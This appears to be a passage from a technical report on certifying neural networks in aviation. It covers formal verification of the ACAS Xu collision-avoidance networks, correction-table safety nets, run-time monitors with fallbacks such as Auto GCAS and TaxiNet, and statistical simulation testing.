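A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of "on" and "off" units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every example. It extended the simplex method so that it rarely has to consider the cases separately. The program temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, and repairs the mismatches as it searches. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five attempts to repair the same unit.

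The program also works out the range of each sum. If a unit calculates x + 2 and x lies between −1 and 1, the sum is always positive, so the unit is always on and needs no split. Every split narrows the ranges of other units. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units determined whether each of the others was on or off.

### The ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks

They tested the method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the distance and direction of another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. It then advises "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong (3° per second) turn to the left or right.

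Its developers had used an optimisation program to score each advisory in a huge number of situations, and stored the scores in a table. The table took more than 2 gigabytes even after they had thinned it by a factor of about 180. For comparison, Christensen and colleagues cite a current flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine times to loss of vertical separation, and each network has 300 ReLUs.

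Earlier checks of the collision avoidance logic used 1.5 million simulated encounters. A network also produces outputs for all the situations between the simulated ones, so Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules and searched for inputs that would violate them.

| Rule in plain words | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
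| 2. In that situation, "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1; violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. If the intruder is close ahead and approaching, never advise "clear" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. If it is close ahead and flying away more slowly, never advise "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. If it is near and approaching from the left, advise "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
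| 6. If it is far enough away, advise "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. With large vertical separation, never advise a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time | – |
| 8. With large vertical separation after "weak left", advise "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9. If an intruder is nearby after "weak right", advise "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. If it is far away after "strong left", advise "clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

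In its formal version, rule 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4° of straight ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, with both aircraft moving at more than 950 feet per second. The proof establishes that "clear of conflict" is not the network's top-ranked advisory for any combination of values in those ranges. The proofs took about 11 minutes per network on average.

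The violation of rule 8 exposed a real fault. The program found a situation in which the network's output differed from the original table, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Collins Aerospace had a similar experience when it analysed a Boeing collision avoidance network with a later tool called Marabou. Cofer reports that the analysis found the aircraft always turned away, as expected, from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

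Katz and colleagues also proved stability around individual inputs. For one of the five inputs they chose, changing each value by up to 0.025 never altered the advisory, but changing each by up to 0.05 could. Proving stability around every input at once requires two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the altered one. Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

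### What verification tools can handle now

The tools have become much faster. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu questions, based on the same ten rules. Three tools resolved all of them, and the rule held in 139 cases and failed in 47. At that limit, the full set would take a tool at most six hours, whereas the answers in the 2017 study took about ten days. The hardware was different, so not all of the gain came from better methods.

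The next table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. The tool mainly works by calculating a range of values for each unit, using a graphics processor, and splitting cases where the ranges are too wide.

| Networks | Adjustable values | Inputs | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
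| Aircraft taxiing, with a built-in image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Image generator joined to a distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| Classifier for photographs of 32 by 32 pixels | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |

The number of inputs that can vary matters at least as much as the size of the network. Although some of the networks with image generators were very large, the tool answered every question about them, probably because each had only four or five inputs. It left more than a third of the questions about the photograph classifiers unanswered after 100 seconds each, although these networks were smaller than the largest generator. The tool's developers had proposed the classifier questions and excluded the easiest ones, so it would have answered a larger share if they had included those.

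Those photographs are also tiny by aviation standards. Even the small section of the picture that Daedalean's second network examined had 16 times as many pixels, and the first network had to search a much larger picture. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. The 2025 competition included a 138-million-parameter image classifier, but tools do not necessarily succeed on every network in the competition.

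A team must also consider whether the tool itself is right. NeuralSAT and CORA both aim to produce real proofs, but under the strict scoring NeuralSAT gave five results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and CORA gave two. NNV reported that the rule held in 190 of the 200 photograph questions, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so their results must conflict on at least 19. For large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would let an aviation team rely on a small checker instead of a large, complicated solver.

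Rounding can also affect whether a rule holds. The organisers found counterexamples that broke a rule on one computer but not on another, so a proof about the trained network on a workstation does not automatically apply on the aircraft. The team can allow for this with the error budget from the previous section. If no installed score differs from the trained one by more than ε, it is enough to prove that the right advisory beats every wrong one by more than 2ε in the trained network, because the rule then still holds if one score rises by ε and the other falls by ε. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on the accumulated error did not guarantee a correct result.

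### Safety nets for known errors

Even a perfect tool would prove only the rules that engineers gave it, and ten rules describe a small part of what a collision avoidance system should do. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), work on a proposal called a safety net that covers much more. It requires every answer to match the original table:

1. Train a network on the whole table.
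2. Run the network on every entry and compare its advisory with the correct one.
3. Store the entries that it gets wrong in a small correction table.
4. In operation, look in the correction table first, and use the network only if the situation is not there.

The network is trained and tested on the same data, contrary to normal practice in machine learning. This is legitimate here because the table contains every situation the system is meant to recognise, so there are no unseen examples. A poor network is just as safe as a good one, but needs a larger correction table.

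They built safety nets for two simplified open-source relatives of the real system, one advising turns and the other advising climbs and descents.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Correct without the correction table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
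| Average time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

With the correction tables, every answer was right. Both systems would fit in the memory of current avionics. Their total sizes are 4.76 and 222.83 MiB, while Christensen and colleagues say a plain table for ACAS X would need 4,096 MiB or more. Even on a much slower processor, both systems should easily meet the requirement for one update a second.

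That comparison overstates the saving. In the simplified turning system, for instance, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, so its table is much smaller than the real one. A plain list with one byte for each correct advisory would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than either safety net as built. They estimate that more compact storage could shrink the larger safety net to about 20 MiB, but it would still save little. The networks could be more useful for the full ACAS Xu, where they expect around 1.2 billion situations per network, but nobody has yet shown how many errors a network would make at that scale.

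The guarantee also applies only at the table's grid points. In operation, the system rounds each real situation to the nearest point, while the original system interpolates between neighbouring points. Two almost identical situations on either side of a rounding boundary could therefore produce different advisories. An earlier safety net from 2021 divided the situations into 304,000 boxes and used proof tools to check the network throughout each box. This check covered the values between grid points, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and with no time left before the loss of vertical separation.

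A safety net works when engineers have a complete table of correct answers that is small enough to check. The fuel gauge described earlier might qualify, because a detailed computer model can calculate the right quantity for any combination of tilt and fuel level. The helicopter weight estimator would not, because nobody can list the true weight for every history of speed, altitude and engine power. Listing the correct answer for every image from a runway camera would be even harder.

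Christensen and colleagues argue that the method meets several of EASA's objectives, including LM-04, because it leaves no error at any grid point. EASA has not endorsed that argument. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept machine learning constituents only if they contain no items at DAL A or B, which would rule out a system whose wrong advice could cause a collision. Cofer is more permissive, arguing that a simple network with a few well-defined sensor inputs could support functions up to DAL A if the team combined full learning assurance with proof, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. For problems with a complete table, safety nets strengthen his case, but the authority would still have to accept that the table is correct.

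### When the proved rule is the wrong rule

Proving that a network meets a requirement does not show that the requirement is right. Rule 3 for ACAS Xu covers head-on encounters only when the aircraft are approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. At that speed they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, during which a strong turn changes the heading by less than 3°. The proof therefore rules out a gross error in the network, but it does not show that the network warns in time. Rule 2 was too strict. It failed for 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks were designed to favour their previous advice.

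Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of how the aircraft move, to prove that following the advice prevents collisions. This is feasible when the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, because engineers can write equations for how each one changes.

Camera inputs make the objection much more serious, because nobody can write "no vehicle on the runway" as limits on pixel values. Researchers therefore often prove that a network's output stays the same when every pixel of a particular picture changes slightly. Such a proof does not cover fog, a different runway or a truck parked at an unusual angle. A network that classified every runway as empty would also pass, since its output would never change. Stability is useful only if the original output is correct, which the team has to establish with labelled pictures.

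The most promising approach is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. In the taxiing example from the competition, a second network generates an artificial camera picture from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent other variations in the scene. Joining this generator to the steering network produces one network with four inputs. Engineers can then state a rule about positions and headings, and a tool can check it for a whole range of them. However, the result applies only to pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a wet taxiway reflecting the sun. The team would need statistical tests to measure how well the artificial pictures represent real ones.

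Researchers have also used detailed three-dimensional maps of indoor scenes to calculate how a picture changes when the camera moves. This avoids relying on a generator, but the movements in the competition were tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A camera on an aircraft would vibrate far more.

Every verification method depends on good requirements, and a formal rule is at least short enough for a pilot or safety engineer to read and challenge. Testers can also learn from a counterexample even when the rule is incomplete, as the ACAS Xu developers did. Even with a proof, a camera function still needs the tests on thousands of independent approaches. Cofer concluded in 2023 that complex networks could not yet meet the objectives for the more critical functions, and the competition results two years later give little reason to disagree about cameras. Designers who want to use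 a camera for such a function can instead have a monitor check each output in flight against something simpler than the image.

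## Limiting the software in flight with monitors and fallbacks

If a team cannot prove before take-off that a function is safe, it may still be able to limit what the function does in the air. In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted function and switches to a trusted fallback when the aircraft comes too close to a safety limit. NASA's adaptive F-15 worked this way, with its conventional control laws as the fallback.

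Suppose a neural network steers a drone along a valley. Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out from the drone's height, position and speed whether it could still escape the ground if the network kept control a moment longer.
3. If it could, the command goes to the flight controls. If not, a switch disconnects the network and connects the fallback, which might be a wings-level climb.
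4. The fallback flies the drone away from the ground.
5. When the drone is well clear and the network's commands are acceptable again, the monitor may reconnect it.

The last step, returning control to the network, needs its own rule. If the monitor took over at 100 metres and returned control at 101, the network might immediately descend again, and control could switch back and forth every few seconds. Designers can prevent this by returning control only at a higher altitude, perhaps 150 metres, or by keeping the fallback in control until the drone lands.

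### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The idea is older than modern machine learning. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple, well-verified one and uses decision logic to switch between them. The standards body ASTM International adapted the approach for drones in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), the first edition of F3269.

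The second edition, F3269-21, is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM still lists as active. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones but expects it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems. Four trusted components surround the untrusted function, which can be anything that has not gone through accepted design assurance, including a neural network, a randomized planner or a part bought from the car industry.

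| Component | Job | On the valley drone |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the other trusted components use them | Rejects a height reading that jumps 500 metres in a tenth of a second |
| Safety monitor | Decides which function should have control | Compares the drone's height with the height it needs to recover |
| Switch | Connects exactly one function at a time | Disconnects the network |
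| Recovery function (the fallback) | Keeps the aircraft within its safety limits | Levels the wings and climbs |

ASTM requires these components to have the DAL that the safety assessment calls for, but the untrusted function does not need it.

Designers set two boundaries. The aircraft must never cross the outer one, called the predefined bounds, and if it does, run-time assurance has failed. The inner one, called the trigger threshold, is where the monitor switches control to the fallback. The fallback may then bring the aircraft back inside the threshold and return control, or hold the aircraft safely between the two boundaries for the rest of the flight.

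The protection also has a limited range:

coverage = (states from which a fallback can recover) ∩ (states in which a monitor can detect trouble)

The symbol ∩ means that both must be true. If a drone's only fallback is a parachute that needs 60 metres to open, run-time assurance does not cover flight below 60 metres, however good the monitor is. ASTM requires designers to work out this coverage and use the system only inside it.

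### Calculating when to switch

The monitor has to switch early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose the drone is descending towards flat ground at v metres per second. The monitor, the switch and the fallback need t seconds to detect the problem, transfer control and level the wings. The fallback then accelerates the drone upwards at a metres per second squared until it stops descending. Over the whole recovery,

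height lost = vt + v²/(2a)

The first term is the descent during the delay, and the second is the descent during the pull-up. Designers then add a minimum clearance, here 25 metres, to allow for errors in the map and the height measurement. With a delay of one second and an upward acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the results are:

| Descent rate | Lost during the delay | Lost during the pull-up | Clearance | Switch at |
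|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 5 m | 25 m | 40 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m | 45 m | 25 m | 100 m |
| 60 m/s | 60 m | 180 m | 25 m | 265 m |

No fixed height suits all three cases. A threshold of 100 metres would let the fastest drone hit the ground, and one of 265 metres would interrupt safe, gentle descents. A fixed warning time can fail too. At 30 metres per second, the recovery takes four seconds and 75 metres, so a monitor that switched two seconds before impact would do so at 60 metres, 15 metres too low.

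The table assumes that the network holds a steady descent until the switch takes control from it. If the network instead pushed the nose down during the delay and added 5 metres per second to the descent rate, the middle case would use about 94 metres instead of 75, and the drone would clear the ground by only 6 metres. The threshold must therefore allow for the worst command the network could give before the switch acts.

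A real aircraft also turns, slows down and flies over uneven ground, so its computer has to predict the escape instead of using a short formula. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that repeatedly simulates the fallback manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. It calculates

safety margin = min(smallest margin to any limit over the next T seconds, margin inside the fallback's safe region after T seconds)

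The first part checks that the aircraft stays within its limits during the escape. The second checks that the escape ends in a state, such as level flight, in which the fallback can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. Without the second part, a monitor that predicted only five seconds ahead could approve a manoeuvre that led to a crash after six seconds.

Their design blends the two commands instead of switching between them:

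command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

Far from the limits, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. λ rises towards 1 as the safety margin shrinks, so the aircraft never has to switch abruptly from one command to the other.

The team tested this on VISTA, a modified F-16, with a human pilot acting as the untrusted function. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within limits on acceleration, altitude and area, even when the pilot tried to exceed them. If the scenarios had been a random sample of service conditions, 14 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 19%, but the scenarios were chosen. Blending also conflicts with ASTM's rule that the switch must connect exactly one function at a time. ASTM expects users to tailor its architecture, but an applicant would have to justify this change to the authority.

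### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best in-service evidence for monitors and fallbacks comes from ground collision avoidance systems, which supervise the pilot. ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as its first worked example and treats the pilot as the untrusted function, because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness. The US Air Force began fitting its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16s in September 2014.

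*F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explains that the system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If it finds that a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In ASTM's description of such systems, the pilot regains control once the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain.

Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither organisation dates its total, so the figures may differ only because one page was updated more recently. The system was still in use in May 2026, when Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) showed technicians maintaining its components.

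In two incidents over a test range in Nevada, pilots lost consciousness under high acceleration. Popular Science reports that the system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and that both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery. The formula above helps explain these heights. A jet descending at 200 metres per second, with a one-second delay and an upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, would lose 700 metres, or about 2,300 feet.

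The laboratory states that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The 98% figure is the developer's estimate, and confirming it would require counting the crashes that the system failed to prevent as well as its saves.

The totals also leave out nuisance activations, in which the system takes over when the pilot is in no danger. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so an early threshold would interrupt them regularly and might lead them to distrust the system. A later threshold interrupts them less but leaves less room for error. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes an official who said the system acted "at the very last possible second" in its first save, during a strafing attack.

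Auto GCAS had an easier task than many monitors for learned software will have. The ground does not move, the Air Force could map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Even so, a system that relies on a terrain map cannot avoid a new mast that is missing from the map. Auto GCAS's record is strong evidence that an automatic fallback can save aircraft, but it does not show that a monitor can detect whether a neural network has interpreted an image correctly.

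### A taxiing network under several monitors

Collins Aerospace worked on that harder problem with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota in Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Their test case was TaxiNet, a network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway or taxiway.

TaxiNet, which has 24 layers according to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), uses a camera picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading error in degrees. A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), an aircraft using such a system had to stay within 2 metres of the centreline, to keep it well away from the edge of the pavement.

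*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins combined this network with ideas from Simplex and ASTM F3269. Three monitors estimate the distance from the centreline without using the network, and a fourth checks whether the network's input resembles its training data.

| Monitor | Method | Use | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up movements from GPS velocity | Preferred estimate | Lost or inaccurate satellite signal |
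| Computer vision | Finds the painted line from edges and patterns | When GPS is missing or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position | Worn, wet or hidden markings |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When the other two are unavailable | Errors that grow quickly with time |
| Confidence | Compares the input with the training data | Allows a return to normal after an intervention | Unfamiliar pictures that look familiar |

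The inertial monitor can only fill a short gap. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared would put its position estimate off by 2 metres after 20 seconds, which is the maximum permitted distance from the centreline. A selector therefore continually picks the monitor with the most reliable estimate.

The system can command the aircraft to keep its normal speed, slow down or halt. It bases this choice on both the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. An aircraft taxiing at 25 knots with its heading 3° off, and braking at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 41 metres to stop and drifts sideways by 2.2 metres on the way. At half the speed, it would drift only about 0.5 metres. Slowing early also gives the network time to improve its estimate and may avoid an unnecessary stop on an active runway, which is itself a hazard.

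The team tested the design with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning pictures and tested at four in the afternoon, when the shadows are different. Another was trained only on afternoon pictures and tested at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors detected the danger and intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The team also generated the selector and the logic for slowing and stopping from formal specifications, with mathematical proof that both matched the specifications.

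The demonstrations show that monitors can contain one known type of defect. They do not show how often monitors miss errors or cause unnecessary stops, and some monitors were more independent of the network than others. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists hidden centreline markings as one possible cause of an aircraft leaving the runway. Hidden markings would affect both the network and the computer-vision monitor, but not GPS.

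In 2021, Boeing also used a Cessna 208 to demonstrate a neural network trained to plan a path around another aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) reports that in more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. The developers concluded that the 2% failure rate was too high for the network to work alone and said it needed a monitor.

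Collins later built run-time assurance around a neural network planner for collision avoidance. In the demonstration Cofer presented in 2023, one part of the monitor predicted the other aircraft's path, and another predicted the test aircraft's path under both the network's plan and a conventional backup plan. A selector then chose a plan that kept the aircraft well apart. The tests included a moving storm and a deliberately defective network.

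A backup planner may not help much with Boeing's 2% of failures, because in most of them the aircraft started so close together that Osipychev and colleagues considered a conflict inevitable. No fallback can recover from such a position, so preventing these conflicts requires an earlier alert.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A monitor can miss an unsafe output or switch to the fallback when nothing is wrong. Unnecessary switches can cause more accidents than missed unsafe outputs, though designers tend to worry about the misses.

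Suppose a network produces an unsafe output once in 10,000 flight hours. The monitor misses one in 1,000 of these, switches unnecessarily once every 100 hours, and calls on a fallback that fails once in 10,000 uses. The probability of an accident per hour is then about

u(m + f) + sf

where u is the rate of unsafe outputs, m the share that the monitor misses, f the chance that the fallback fails when used, and s the rate of unnecessary switches.

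| Path to an accident | Calculation | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses an unsafe output | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| The monitor switches correctly, but the fallback fails | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| The monitor switches unnecessarily, and the fallback fails | 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | 1.11 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total risk is about 11 times the usual 10⁻⁷ target for a hazardous failure, because unnecessary switches cause nine-tenths of it. If the designers counted only missed errors, they would conclude that the monitor meets the target and makes the network a thousand times safer.

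Making the monitor stricter could make things worse. If designers cut missed errors to one in 10,000 but doubled the unnecessary switches, the total would rise to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Cutting unnecessary switches to one every 1,000 hours instead would lower the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁷. For this reason, ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms, though it leaves the figure to them.

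The monitor's miss rate is the hardest number to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than one unsafe output in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 unsafe outputs without a miss. The network in the example would take 30 million flight hours to produce that many. Testers therefore have to create unsafe outputs artificially, as Collins did with its badly trained networks, and argue that these resemble the real ones. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) acknowledge in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* that the effectiveness of measures like run-time monitoring is difficult to judge, and propose a way to assess it.

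The calculation also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent of the conditions that caused the unsafe output. As with redundant channels, shared failures can account for most of the total. If one unsafe output in ten occurs in low sun that also blinds the monitor, missed errors alone cause 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, a hundred times the figure in the table.

### How much a monitor can carry

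The argument for relying on the monitor is mainly practical. No method can yet prove that a large vision network is correct, but a program that compares height with terrain is small enough for DO-178C to work as intended. If the trusted parts keep the aircraft within its limits whatever the network does, developers can also improve the network with less recertification. ASTM lists this as a benefit of its architecture.

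Software vendors were offering a version of this before 2020. In Military Embedded Systems' *AI in safety-certification efforts evolving*, Ray Petty of Wind River suggested isolating the AI in a part of the computer with no safety function and having monitors check its output. Rupert (2022) asks in *Certification Considerations for Flight Critical Complex Non-traditionally Developed Software* whether such protections could remove the need to certify the AI.

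Monitors can't entirely remove the need for evidence of how often the network goes wrong. In the formula above, the risk from missed errors is proportional to the network's rate of unsafe outputs. If that rate were one in 100 hours instead of one in 10,000, the same monitor would let errors through at 10⁻⁵ per hour. ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to compensate for a poor design. A monitor can reduce the evidence that the network needs, but only by as much as tests of the monitor can justify.

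Monitors are also much better at checking an aircraft's position than at checking what a camera image shows. GPS and a runway database can show that a landing system is aiming at the wrong place, but not that a fuel truck is parked on the runway. To detect the truck, a monitor needs another source of information, such as radar or a ground system that reports every vehicle's position. Without one, it probably needs a second vision network, which is as hard to verify as the first. The input manager's checks don't solve this, because the network can misread an image that arrives intact and in the right format. Cofer raised the same doubt in 2020, asking whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network.

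A safe fallback is easiest to find when the aircraft can stop or climb away. A taxiing aircraft can usually brake, and one on approach can usually abandon the landing and try again, but an aircraft that is short of fuel may have to land on the first attempt. Some fallbacks also depend on the pilot, who may need several seconds to understand the problem after watching an automatic landing for ten minutes without touching the controls. An aircraft descending at 3.5 metres per second loses another 17.5 metres of height if the pilot takes five seconds longer to respond, so a monitor that relies on the pilot has to switch to the fallback earlier and will probably raise more false alarms.

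Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of a safety monitor on small drones. The monitor ran independently of the unassured autopilot, assessed the risk in real time, and could start an emergency plan automatically or through the pilot. On a small drone, that plan can be as simple as landing at once. A passenger aircraft over the middle of an ocean can't do that, so its fallback may have to fly the aircraft for hours.

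Run-time assurance therefore best suits functions whose dangers can be detected by independent sensors measuring quantities such as height, position and acceleration, and whose fallback works throughout the ODD. The taxiing system mostly meets these conditions, as long as GPS is available. A network that detects vehicles on the runway meets them only if the airport supplies an independent source of the vehicles' positions.

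FAA research treats monitors as only a partial answer. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), the final report on a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024, assessed run-time assurance and contingency management (planning what the aircraft will do when something fails) as ways to reduce risk. It still calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and recommends more research into real-time monitoring and how people and AI work together. Until such standards exist, an applicant who wants to use a monitor to reduce the evidence required for a network has to agree on the size of the reduction with the authority for each project.

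## Testing in simulation and in flight

Engineers can fly a network that nobody has proved safe, and learn from its mistakes, if the aircraft also carries a monitor and a fallback. Because the software will sometimes fail, they need to measure how often it fails, in which conditions, and how badly, rather than only whether it passes, as they would in a conventional test.

### Repeating one scenario

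Suppose a drone's route planner, which works by random sampling, must get past a radio mast in a gusty crosswind and stay at least 50 metres away from it. Testers simulate this 59 times, with new random draws and new gusts each time, and the drone always keeps its distance. If the planner failed in 5% of such runs, the probability of this result would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

The testers can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in this scenario is below about 5%. That is a weak claim for a drone that will pass many masts. A planner that fails once in 50 attempts still has a 30% chance of completing all 59 runs. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, by the test-time formula given earlier.

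Recording the closest distance in each run, instead of only a pass or a fail, gives more information for the same effort. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of further runs in the scenario will stay farther from the mast than the worst of the 59 did. The planner gets the same perfect score whether its worst run passed at 140 metres, which is a comfortable margin, or at 52 metres, which leaves almost none. Distances also distinguish a run that passes at 48 metres from one that hits the mast, although both count as failures.

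None of this applies to a stronger wind or a second mast. If the planner were a frozen network that made no random choices, all the variation would have to come from the gusts, sensor noise and starting positions.

### From a list of conditions to a flight

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends alternating between large batches of cheap, simplified tests and small numbers of accurate, expensive ones. For the drone, the work could go like this:

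1. Define the scenario space: the conditions that could affect the drone, their ranges, and how often they occur together in service.
2. Sample that space in simulation to estimate how often the drone fails.
3. Search it for the conditions in which the drone fails or comes close to failing.
4. Fly some of the simulated scenarios and compare the results with the simulator's predictions.
5. Choose further flight points where a result would teach the team most.
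6. Extend the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the drone may fly, in small steps.
7. After each software change, repeat the tests that the change could affect.

The results of one step can send the team back to an earlier one. If flight results contradict the simulator, the guidebook advises the team to find and fix the flaw in the model, then rerun the large batch.

### Ten conditions at five levels

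According to the guidebook, an autonomous system can meet billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and other conditions. Ten conditions with five levels each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute per run, a single simulator would need almost 19 years to try them all. A thousand simulators could do it in a week, but would need more than a year to run each combination 59 times. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to run, and the claims that the results can support depend on how they choose.

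| Method | How it chooses runs | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | In the proportions expected in service | An average failure rate | Rare failures |
| Pairwise design | So that every pair of settings occurs together | That no pair of settings reliably causes failure | Failures that need three or more settings, or occur only sometimes |
| Adaptive search | Uses earlier results to look for trouble | That failures exist, and where | How often they occur in service |
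| Rare-event sampling | Runs dangerous conditions more often, then corrects for it | The risk from a known danger | Dangers that nobody included |

A pairwise design covers every combination of settings for each pair of conditions in relatively few runs. Ten conditions with five settings each form 45 pairs with 25 combinations per pair, or 1,125 combinations in total. Each run covers 45 of these, and a standard design of 50 runs covers every one twice. If the drone always fails when a strong crosswind coincides with a heavy load, this design will find the fault. If the failure also requires low sun, the design will probably miss it, because any three conditions have 125 combinations of settings and 50 runs can include at most 40% of those. The design will also probably miss a fault that a pair of settings triggers only one time in ten, since the two runs with that pair have an 81% chance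 of not showing it.

Adaptive search concentrates runs near the point where success turns to failure. If the drone copes with no wind and fails in a 40-knot crosswind, testers can try 20 knots, then 10 or 30 depending on the result, and find the limit to within one knot in six runs. Testing every knot would take about 40. This method assumes there is only one limit and each run gives a clear answer, so a drone with a randomised planner needs repeated runs at each wind speed. When ten conditions vary, a program has to fit an approximate model to the results so far and use it to choose the next run. The guidebook recommends such searches partly for choosing real-world tests. The searches can't provide a failure rate, because 40 failures in 200 runs that a program chose for being dangerous do not mean the drone will fail on a fifth of its flights.

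Rare-event sampling can recover a rate by correcting for the choice. Suppose a severe gust occurs on one flight in 10,000 and makes the drone fail 20% of the time. The resulting failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, so ordinary sampling would take 50,000 runs on average to produce one such failure. Testers can instead put the gust in half of 1,000 runs and see about 100 failures. The gust is then 5,000 times as common as in service, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure:

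estimated rate = 100 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵

The estimate would be far too low if severe gusts were ten times as common as the team believed. It also leaves out every other cause of failure. Even if all 500 runs without the gust succeed, they show only that the failure rate in ordinary conditions is below about 0.6%, which is 300 times the estimate for the gust. The tests therefore do not support reporting 2 × 10⁻⁵ as the drone's overall failure rate.

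### Checking the simulator

All of these numbers come from the simulated drone. To find out whether they also hold for the real one, the team has to fly some of the same scenarios and compare the results. The guidebook advises comparing the spread as well as the average.

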